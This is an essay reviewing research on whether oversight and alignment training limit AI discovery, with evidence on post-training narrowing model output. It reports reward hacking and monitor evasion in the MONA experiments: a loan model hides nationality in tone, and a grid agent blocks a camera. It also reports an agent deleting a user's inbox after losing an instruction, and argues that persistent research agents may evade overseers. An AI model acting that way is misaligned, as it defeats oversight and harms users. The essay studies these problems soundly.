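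In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it in the rewritten text. The model conveyed nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and the same figures for an English teacher in doubtful terms. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the form had little effect on its performance.

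The third setting was a small grid with two blocks, where an agent had to push one into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

All three settings contain a strategy that overseers would fail to notice and would regret, but none contains an overlooked strategy that they would welcome, which is the case that matters for discovery. The experiments therefore measure MONA's benefits much better than its drawbacks. The closest they come to testing the drawbacks is in the grid world, where the researchers added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed to optimise further ahead on its own to do the task well.

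Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 "would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA". DeepMind's program played the move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and top players took it for a blunder, understanding only after the game that it was brilliant. Writing in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose capacity for harm they judged to be limited. They present it as a point on a trade-off between finding excellent new strategies and having good evidence that a system's actions are beneficial.

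The usual reply is that checking an idea is easier than finding one. Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a pencil can check that 83 and 97 do. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about plans, which are easier to evaluate than to devise. An overseer can also get help, such as by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, where people bet on whether a proposal will work. It is acceptable for this to be slow and expensive because it happens in training rather than in use. But traders betting on the loan model might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so push the overseer to approve the cheating.

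The reply works well for finished results but less well for plans. Move 37 was easy to judge once the game was over, and a proof is easy to judge once it is written. MONA requires plans to be judged beforehand. When the researchers instead based approval on how a frozen copy of the model scored after finishing the loan task, the cheating came back. Judging beforehand is an awkward restriction for an experimental science, because the result of an experiment is the best evidence that the idea was good. A system trained with MONA could use the result to decide what to propose next. But training could not reward it for a proposal that reviewers disliked and that turned out to be right when tested, so it would struggle to learn better scientific taste than its reviewers have.

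In mathematics, the restriction might hinder discovery very little. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. With a reliable proof checker, that unit could be an entire formal proof. The checker's result would then be an immediate reward, and nobody would have to see in advance why the strategy would work.

The argument is sound for training that relies on approval in advance, but people can also intend a system to find things they could not have foreseen, and judge it by results. Judging by results is safe when the measure of success is hard to cheat, as it is in Go. Oversight and discovery conflict most where results are easy to fake and people have poor foresight, as in much of empirical science.

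### Searches that nobody steers

The approval argument assumes that people are directing the system towards a goal. An open-ended search has no fixed target and keeps producing new things, as biological evolution does. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that such searches have an inherent tension between creativity and control.

On one account, the tension comes from the gap between what an experimenter wants and the rule that drives the search. In an ordinary machine learning project the two are close, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the rule is more like a guess about what will lead to interesting results. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not intelligence, yet it produced human beings, who developed aims of their own and invented birth control. Because the rule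 didn't specify the outcome, evolution could produce something so unexpected, but its products were also free to ignore the rule.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, researchers study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell one another. The free society would probably discover more, including better biological and nuclear weapons, while the controlled one would probably make slow progress.

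Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more formal case. They use a definition of open-endedness that depends on how well an observer can predict a system's output. Write $e_t(s)$ for the expected error when an observer who has seen everything up to time $t$ predicts the output at a later time $s$. The system is producing novelty if, for any later time $t'$, there is a still later time $t^*$ whose output is harder for that observer to predict:

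$$e_t(t^*) > e_t(t')$$

The definition also requires that seeing more of the history improves prediction, which rules out random noise. Mathematics since 1900 might be a rough example. Someone who had read everything up to 1900 would find each later generation's work stranger than the last, but would predict the work of the 1960s better after reading everything through the 1950s.

The argument from this definition is that a search that keeps producing novelty becomes unpredictable to its overseers, who cannot keep a system within limits if they cannot predict what it will do. On this argument, the more creative a search is, the less its overseers can control it. This too is about alignment in the strict sense, specifically staying within the limits overseers set. Sheth and colleagues go further and describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two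 must worsen the third.

The first premise follows from the definition, but the second does not. The definition measures surprise, and surprising things need not be harmful. A program that kept printing increasingly strange theorems would satisfy it without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues define a failure of alignment in similar terms, and they acknowledge that it cannot be derived from their two conditions alone. Their evidence for the triangle is also weak. They cite OpenClaw, a popular software agent whose public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. An audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the agent. This is a good reason to worry about security in fast-growing software, but nobody measured whether the skills were novel.

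Examples from biology are also inconclusive. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape the products of an open-ended process after the fact. They also note that cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. They conclude that existing evidence does not settle whether the tension can be productively resolved.

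One reply is that overseers can restrict what a search does without restricting the ideas it generates. An overseer who cannot predict the next output can still review it before anyone acts on it. Laboratories similarly regulate chemists' experiments but not their ideas. Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend isolated test environments and limits on real-world actions, and say that their concern is "not creativity itself" but unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe. Ecoffet and colleagues expected searches to run in simulation anyway, because real-world runs were too expensive.

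This reply seems right for most of science, but not all. Some ideas are dangerous as soon as someone writes them down, such as a method for making a pathogen more lethal. For these, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested a test in which a search must reach a list of wanted discoveries without producing any from an unwanted list. Sciences that depend on experiments face a different problem, because simulations leave things out. If every real experiment needs human permission, the system can still generate ideas freely, and the main drawback is that testing them takes longer.

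The limits placed on an agent also have to stay in force. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was instructed to ask before acting on a user's email. The software discarded that instruction when it compressed the agent's working memory, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The failure involved no creativity, and it suggests that a limit the agent has to remember is much weaker than one built into its permissions.

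### Whether research needs persistence

Even a search in a closed environment may require working on a problem for a long time. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has raised the concern that the danger lies in such long tasks. Original research runs into obstacles that nobody anticipated, so a system that does it has to keep pursuing its goal and find ways around them. Limits set by humans can also be obstacles, so a system good enough at this may get around its overseers too, and an AI capable of original research will be hard to keep within those limits. If this is right, discovery conflicts with the goal of alignment itself, and changing how developers train on preferences would not remove the conflict.

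Einstein would not have reached general relativity if he had given up at the first serious setback. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, recounts how Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that acceleration mimics gravity, and reached the final equations only in November 1915. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close in 1913, but they discarded the right approach because they wrongly believed it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein spent the next two years defending the worse theory they had adopted instead, before finally abandoning it.

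The loan experiment, in which the model found a way around a ban on using nationality, is a less convincing example of the second half than it first appears. The task had only two steps, so it hardly required persistence. Farquhar and colleagues also report that in one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone instead of mentioning it. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The model was using forbidden information, but it was probably not working around the monitor.

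The grid world is better evidence. The further ahead an agent optimised, the better it tended to perform and the more often it blocked the camera. Both effects came from the same change in training, roughly as the argument predicts. But the grid world is a toy environment with a badly specified reward, and with a correct reward the agent would have gained nothing by blocking the camera.

Several systems count against this argument because they found new things without any broad goal. FunSearch, which Sheth and colleagues cite for its expense, needed about a million iterations to find a better rule for packing items into bins. Its persistence came from the surrounding search, not from the language model inside it. Each call to the model was a short task, and stopping the search only required stopping the loop. AlphaGo and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal proofs, likewise worked towards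 a narrow measure of success.

Unlike Einstein, all of these systems had a reliable way of scoring candidates. The reply is therefore strong for mathematics, programming and some kinds of design, but weak for work in which much of the difficulty is deciding what would count as success. Even in that work, a scientist can provide the persistence by working on the question for eight years and giving the system bounded pieces of it, although the work then moves at the scientist's pace.

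Pursuing a goal stubbornly is also different from refusing to be stopped. A good doctoral student may work around dozens of failed experiments and still leave when the laboratory closes. It is not yet known whether training can reliably produce this mix of persistence and willingness to stop in an AI system. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. They warn that a model might still pursue goals from other sources, such as a character its developers had given it.

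### Alignment as an aid to discovery

There is also a case that alignment helps discovery. Wolf's essay describes AI systems as yes-men, and their flattery is itself a failure of alignment. Science depends on people pointing out one another's mistakes, so a system that was better aligned, in the strict sense, would be a better scientific colleague.

*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) takes a version of this position. It argues that training models to be generally helpful and harmless does not guarantee good science, and it cites critiques which found that such training produces agreeable answers at the expense of accurate ones. Its criticism of "general AI alignment" is mostly about preference training. It calls instead for AI systems that more closely match the aims of scientists, which is alignment in the strict sense applied to one profession.

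One proposal sets out five norms for AI systems in science. People should be able to trace a conclusion back to its evidence, check it against nature and understand what drives it. The system should express the right amount of uncertainty, and it should either make claims that fit established knowledge or openly identify the conflict. Developers could write such norms into a "scientific constitution", a set of principles against which a model evaluates and revises its own output. They could also reward the individual steps of a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

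This matters in practice mainly because testing bad ideas uses up experiments. Abram Demski has warned about AI research output that is plausible but poor. In an invented example, a system proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 5 are good, and a reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The laboratory receives 4 good hypotheses and 19 bad ones, so it runs about 6 experiments for each success. If training on approval teaches the system to make bad hypotheses as persuasive as good ones, the reviewer approves 80% of the bad ones too. The laboratory then receives 4 good hypotheses and 76 bad ones, and runs 20 experiments for each success. The system has as many good ideas as before, but a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments now finds about one of them instead of three or four.

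An AI system can also fail to give scientists what they want without flattering anyone. Thais and colleagues cite GNoME, a DeepMind system optimised to predict which crystal structures would be stable in theory. It predicted 2.2 million new crystals, but materials scientists who examined the results described them as largely impossible to synthesise and lacking in utility. GNoME was good at predicting theoretical stability, but that was only a proxy for what the scientists wanted.

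MONA would not solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues state that it cannot prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering answer is a one-step hack. A system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a reviewer think that a proposal will work. Approval is thus a form of oversight that can make a system less aligned, which is another reason to distinguish oversight from alignment.

The argument shows that alignment helps people find the good ideas among those a system offers and makes the system a more useful critic. It does not show that an aligned system would come up with more good ideas, because honesty does not produce ideas. A perfectly honest system might correctly report that it has nothing new to suggest.

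Some of the norms could also work against originality, depending on how developers apply them. A system may contradict established findings as long as it says so, but a model trained on thousands of expert ratings might learn that agreeing with them is safer. If the reward for each step of the reasoning came from experts' opinions, Christiano's limit would return, because a step would earn reward only if the experts could see its merit.

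Thais and colleagues would probably not regard this as much of a loss. They hold that science aims at human understanding, and that an oracle that gave correct predictions without intelligible reasons would not be doing science. In their view, even AlphaFold falls short of this aim, because it predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining why they fold as they do. Someone who mainly wants a working drug will weigh this differently. An unexplained but correct prediction can be new, important and worth testing, which makes it a novel scientific idea in the ordinary sense, even though it still needs explaining.

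### Whether the obstacle is somewhere else

Much of this dispute is irrelevant if language models cannot make discoveries for reasons unrelated to alignment. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that they lack abduction, one of the three kinds of reasoning that science needs. Deduction works out what follows from known rules, induction finds general rules in many observations, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but is "structurally incapable" of the leap a scientist makes to new basic assumptions.

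Zahavy's case rests on general relativity. He argues that Einstein could not have found the theory by induction, because Newton's theory already explained almost all the data. Experiments had confirmed the equality of gravitational and inertial mass to about one part in a billion, and the one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it has to start from assumptions. Zahavy says Einstein got his by imagining physical experience, such as that of a person falling from a roof who feels no gravity. A model that has only read about falling has no such experience to draw on.

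Zahavy's claim in *LLMs can't jump* is narrower than the title suggests. Zahavy grants that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions, and that it might have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that models can choose the best explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. Zahavy argues that they cannot invent a kind of cause for which no description yet exists. On Boden's account, most of what working scientists do is exploration within an accepted style of thinking, so most of science could remain open to language models even if Zahavy is right about revolutions.

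Zahavy may also be wrong about revolutions. The point about missing errors applies to a system learning to fit data, but a trained model does not need an error in the data to propose an idea. Zahavy says that a clash between two ways of doing physics drove Einstein, and he thinks a model could plausibly find such a clash in the literature. His remaining argument is that Einstein relied on imagined experience, and the main evidence for this is Einstein's description of his own thinking. Einstein's thought experiment about a falling man can be described in one sentence, and a model trained on many descriptions of falling might be able to reason from it. Zahavy offers no experiment to show otherwise. He proposes using a "world model", a simulated environment in which a system can intervene and see what happens, for example by cutting an elevator's cable.

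Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, sees a different obstacle. In a talk covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He argued that generative models can produce something new but cannot tell on their own whether it is any good, so "it flickers away and is lost".

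Sutton's criticism applies to models that do not evaluate their own output while running. He regards AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and the programming assistant Claude Code as capable of true discovery because each can check whether a result is good, for example whether a move raises the chance of winning or a program passes its tests. The Decoder notes that it is still unclear how far this approach extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

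Sutton's account is the easier of the two to accept, partly because it fits the successes as well as the failures. It also bears on oversight, because someone or something has to evaluate the ideas. If a proof checker evaluates them, the system can find proofs that no mathematician would have thought promising. If people evaluate them by saying which ideas they like, the system cannot reliably keep ideas that are better than they look, which is the limit Christiano described.

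### Predictions about removing preference training

These positions lead to different predictions about what would happen if developers removed preference training and changed nothing else. The predictions below are inferences from the arguments. Zahavy, for example, does not discuss preference training.

| Position | Expected effect of removing preference training | Change that should matter more |
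|---|---|---|
| Overseers reward only what they recognise | Little gain unless a reward based on results takes its place | Reliable checks on finished work |
| Creativity requires giving up control | More varied output and more unwanted output | Freer search in a closed environment |
| Research requires persistent goals | Almost none, since persistence comes from training on long tasks | Short tasks inside a search that people control |
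| Alignment helps discovery | Less flattery, but no gain in accuracy | Rewards for accuracy and honest dissent |
| Models cannot invent new assumptions (Zahavy) | None on the ability to invent them | Simulated worlds to experiment in |
| Models cannot evaluate their output (Sutton) | More novel ideas, with no better means of picking out good ones | An evaluator that runs alongside the model |

Nothing in a base model's training rewards it for strategies that people would not have thought of, so the prediction about overseers can hold even when their approval is removed. AlphaGo, by contrast, found Move 37 because it was rewarded for winning. The prediction about flattery needs qualifying too, because a base model has no reward for pleasing anyone but will still flatter when the text it is continuing seems to call for it.

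A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between several of these positions. Researchers would give a base model and the assistant made from it the same scientific problems, once with a reliable evaluator to select among their answers and once without. If Sutton is right, adding the evaluator should improve the results much more than switching to the base model does. If preference training narrows the range of ideas, the base model should gain more from the evaluator than the assistant does, because its answers are more varied. If Zahavy is right, none of the four combinations should produce a new basic assumption about the physical world.

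## Comparisons of models before and after alignment training

Several research teams have run simpler versions of this experiment, comparing a base model with the assistant made from it or measuring a model's output after each stage of post-training. Most used tasks far from science, such as picking random numbers, writing short poems or solving school mathematics problems. Post-training usually made the models' output less varied. Their findings differ on how much of the lost variety was valuable, and the stage that caused the loss varies between models.

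An early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) by Robert Kirk and colleagues, had mixed results. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), Kirk's team trained models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to summarise text, by imitation and by RLHF. The RLHF models' summaries varied less in both wording and meaning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, this held for repeated summaries of one text and for summaries of different texts, but Kirk's team found no meaningful difference when the models followed general instructions.

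### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where predictable answers are bad. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to four aligned versions of each. One was Meta's own assistant, and the other three came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe: imitation of good answers, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning.

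West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers per model. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 7. The post-trained versions favoured 7 much more, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread, or more. Meta's assistant gave 7 most of the time. People also tend to pick 7, so the base models had probably learned this bias from human text, and post-training exaggerated it.

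The trained models looked better when they had to give ten numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tülu versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, largely because they avoided repeats. A random list would have no repeats only about once in 650 attempts, but every trained model produced this kind of list most often. The base models' lists most often contained three repeats, as random lists do. A scientist who asks for ten hypotheses wants no repeats, so a model that is poor at randomness can still give a useful list.

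In the games, a model lost points for being predictable, because its opponent was a program that could see its probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move. Scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In hide and seek, a model that chose its hiding place at random would score 71. The larger base model scored 51, and Meta's assistant scored −38. In rock paper scissors, where random play scores 0, the base model scored −15 and the assistant scored −50.

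In a test closer to creative work, the larger base model, Meta's assistant and the finished Tülu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. Paid annotators compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but never the one rated most pleasant. Its coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the Tülu model's begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

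Annotators' preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on their choices would therefore have rewarded pleasant poems but not original ones, which fits the suspicion that raters favour the familiar. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 poems from each model, and a poem can seem original because it is odd.

### Next words and concepts

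Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many next tokens a model is effectively choosing between. Their branching factor is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible answers. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4.

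On tasks that included exam questions, news and stories, Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models had branching factors roughly two to five times those of their aligned versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an aligned one. If those factors held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 equally likely openings and the aligned model between two and three. The factor usually fell as an answer went on in both kinds of model, so post-training does not explain all of the predictability.

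Yang and colleagues then gave base models a short opening in an assistant's style, such as "Sure", and their branching factor fell too. They hypothesise that post-training mostly steers a model towards predictable kinds of text it had already learned, without fundamentally changing it. If so, some of the missing variety is still in the model, and a different opening might bring it out. But the branching factor measures variety in tokens, and a model can word the same idea in many ways, so a higher branching factor doesn't necessarily mean more varied ideas.

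*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) measured differences in ideas using tests that psychologists had given to people. It treated repeated runs of a model as 150 individuals and asked each one twice which colour it associated with each of 199 words. If individuals have different concepts of optimism, two people's colours for the word will differ more than one person's two answers do. People scored 15.8 on a measure of this gap, and every model scored well below that. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without that training. The difference was statistically clear but only 3% of the human score, so most of the models' shortfall was probably there before preference training.

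A second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate whether the population held more than one concept of a finch. Preference training was again associated with less diversity, although the Gemma models were a partial exception. The study provides little evidence about base models because the only one it included gave too many invalid answers. In the remaining pairs, both models had already been trained to follow instructions, and one had extra preference training based on judgements from AI systems rather than people.

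### Different models, similar answers

Models other than Llama also produce narrow output. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 assistants 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many different ways, such as a request for a riddle, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each assistant. A trained classifier, which agreed with human labels 79% of the time, grouped answers that a user would regard as equivalent. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers out of ten on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. On a subset of the prompts, eight people from one institution gave more varied answers than most of the models did.

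Smaller models often gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 3.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, but the larger model scored higher when quality was also counted. The models tested were leading ones in early 2025. The main results include no base models, so they show how narrow the assistants' answers were but not the cause.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models converge on similar answers. In its best-known example, it describes the models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" as falling into two clusters. This convergence casts doubt on whether a scientist could recover some variety by asking several companies' assistants, which would work if each assistant were narrow in its own way.

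In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute that description. They labelled each response by what it compared time to, and the labels did not fit two clusters. They also object that the original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, since answers to the same prompt share a subject and are bound to be more alike. They attribute much of the reported sameness to this shared subject, although some of it remained with a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, alignment training may not be the cause, since models from different companies probably share much of their pretraining text.

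### Which stage narrows the output

To find which stage of post-training reduces output diversity, researchers need a copy of the same model after each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used Olmo 3, an openly published family of models that includes these copies. They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions from three lines of training. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, by imitating two other models. The Instruct line learns to answer directly, from a wider range of sources. Both then go through direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

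Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning with a program that converts texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The table shows their averages alongside West and Potts's game scores for the larger Tülu models.

| Model and measure | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
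|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, diversity relative to base | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, diversity relative to base | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tülu 3 70B, hide and seek | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B, rock paper scissors | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |

In three of the four rows, the largest drop occurs during imitation training, before any preference training. Preference training accounts for most of the drop in rock paper scissors and much of the drop in hide and seek and in the Instruct line. The final round of reinforcement learning changes little on average.

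The Instruct row is slightly misleading because the Instruct line started from the Think model after its imitation stage, not from the base model. Imitating a wider range of sources therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. This suggests that the breadth of the examples matters more than imitation itself, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Both lines also ended up almost equally narrow. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but may not change its final level.

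*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives a theoretical reason to expect the breadth of the examples to matter. It measures sameness by the probability $C$ that two independent answers to a prompt coincide, and proves that

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the training examples come from and $q$ is the model's. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. If the examples come from two similar models, its answers will be narrow, and if they come from many different people, its answers will be varied.

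The paper tested this on four small assistants. On questions from three social surveys, three of the four initially gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one assistant started out more varied than human programmers. Training on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions, so imitation can correct models that are too varied as well as those that are too narrow. Extra variety isn't necessarily creative, however. It may reflect unusual solutions, or just a poor model of how people write programs.

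The results for verifiable rewards are harder to interpret. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but this may be because training had not changed the models much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In the Instruct line, the same kind of reward removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. This is closer to what Luyten and van der Schaar's theory predicts, with the most common correct solution displacing the others.

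In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer compared training methods more directly by giving them the same one-sided goal. They took six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained copies of a model to favour one side or the other on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Models trained by imitation soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and direct preference optimization and RLHF had the same effect. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse, and it extended to topics left out of the training and to answers in the models' own words. One-sided training data can therefore narrow a model's answers under any of the three methods.

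The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. They usually failed because they could no longer identify which answer fitted the assigned view, and rarely because they refused. Further training on recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability. If post-training similarly weakened a model's ability to distinguish between rival schools of thought in a science, asking an assistant for an unorthodox hypothesis might not be enough to get one. This is speculative, because the experiment concerned cultural values and its training was deliberately more one-sided than that of real assistants.

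None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training. Developers usually mix examples of refusals and safe answers into the data for imitation and preference training, so the effect of those examples can't be determined from a model's output after each stage. Isolating it would require running the same training recipe twice, once with the safety examples and once without. Until someone does that, the claim that safety training makes models conventional lacks direct support from this kind of evidence. There is stronger evidence that narrow imitation data has this effect, at least as strong as the evidence that preference training does.

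### Counting only answers that are good enough

Base models give many bad answers, and variety among bad answers has little value, so Shypula and colleagues counted only answers that met a standard of quality. They gave Llama base models and their trained versions 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left open what the program should do with it, and drew 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it returned a result on every test input without an error. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test input. The basic score was the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

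Preference-trained models produced less varied programs than base models by a standard measure of similarity between programs. When invalid programs earned no credit for diversity, models with every kind of post-training scored higher than the base model, and those trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than those trained only by imitation. The trained models did better because far more of their programs ran. Among valid programs, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than models trained only by imitation. Preference-trained models also did better on a creative writing test when quality was counted, with GPT-4.1 mini judging quality and similarity.

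Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model and a trained model each write 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs run, and all eight are different. The trained model produces 28 that run, but only 14 distinct ones among them. Someone who can test only 32 programs would do better with the trained model. Someone who can easily discard failures might get more distinct working programs by asking the base model for 100. The better model for a search therefore depends on how difficult it is to test candidates, and biological hypotheses are harder to test than formal proofs.

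Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost diversity came from correct answers becoming more alike, rather than from losing a variety of wrong answers. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with a checkable format. The HumanEval figure may be too low, because measures designed for code showed that the Think model's correct programs were structured similarly to one another.

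On GSM8K, the models each solved between 94% and 97% of the problems within 16 attempts. Post-training had made the model much more reliable at the first attempt but added little to what it could solve in 16. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but within 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. In a search where someone can check every attempt, the model with the lower first-attempt score may find more solutions.

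The trade-off is clearer in stories. The finished Olmo assistants lost 63% of the base model's diversity in creative writing, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the diversity but won only about half of its comparisons. The AI judge may favor typical text, as human raters seem to, so the assistants' high win rate doesn't rule out a loss of originality.

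Some of the apparent loss of diversity may also come from the way trained models organise an answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that post-trained models combine information into one longer answer, where a base model would spread it over several. Suppose a base model answers "yes" five times and "no" five times, giving a reason each time, while an assistant gives both reasons in all ten of its answers. The assistant will score far lower on a measure of diversity that compares a model's ten answers with one another, even though each of its answers is more informative. This could explain the narrowing on questions with a few well-known answers. It is less reassuring about rare hypotheses, because a long answer could cover every standard explanation and still leave out an unusual one.

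### Prompts, temperature and measures

Comparisons of base models with assistants could exaggerate the effect of training, because the two seldom receive the same prompt. The assistant's prompt comes in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the reply. *The Price of Format* (2025) links a loss of diversity to the template itself, and Yang and colleagues' experiment with assistant-style openings also suggests that format matters. A base model given a bare instruction may not process it as an instruction, so some of the variety in its output may come from a misinterpreted prompt.

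Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning was making the Think models' answers more alike. When they stopped the models from writing it out, accuracy fell sharply on the harder tasks, but the answers remained about as similar as before. This ruled out one explanation based on format and showed that, at least in this respect, the narrowing was in what the models had learned.

Temperature, the setting for randomness in sampling, also affects how much variety a study measures. A temperature of $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At 0.6, the setting in the Olmo study, a token that was three times as likely as another becomes 6.2 times as likely. The recommended temperature for the Olmo base model is 1.0, so its users would normally see more variety than the study measured. NoveltyBench used a temperature of 1.0, which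 makes its figures hard to compare with the Olmo percentages.

Temperature does not explain the whole difference between base and aligned models. The aligned models' bias towards 7 persisted when West and Potts accounted for temperature. Murthy and colleagues found that raising the temperature to as high as 2.0 increased the variety of colours less than adding text before the question did. Unrelated or scrambled text increased variety more than a description of the person the model was supposed to be. Some of that added variety is probably noise rather than what a scientist would call a different point of view.

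Different measures of diversity can disagree about the same texts. Between the Olmo base model and the finished Think model, a score for varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A study that measured only wording would have found that post-training made the stories more diverse. Scores for meaning also have a weakness that matters for science. Two hypotheses that make opposite predictions about a protein can be scored as very similar because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary.

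### Varied answers and new ideas

Few of these tasks resemble research. Colour associations, riddles and school mathematics have no body of literature to go beyond, and the answers to GSM8K problems are already known. The comparisons of base models with assistants also used open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from 2023 to 2025, because the leading companies do not normally release the base versions of their largest assistants.

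One of the Olmo results does bear on cases where the conventional answer is wrong. On most tasks with a definite answer, taking the most frequent of 16 answers makes a model more accurate or leaves its accuracy about the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. Concentrating a model's output on its most frequent answer would do the same harm in a field whose accepted view is mistaken. But removing post-training would not have corrected the misconceptions, because the base model often gave them too.

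These studies also measure diversity rather than novelty. West and Potts's annotators judged originality, but only by comparing the three models' poems with one another. A poem could be rated the most original without being new to literature, just as the most unusual of fifteen hypotheses could already be in a journal.

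## Experiments that try to widen output without losing safety

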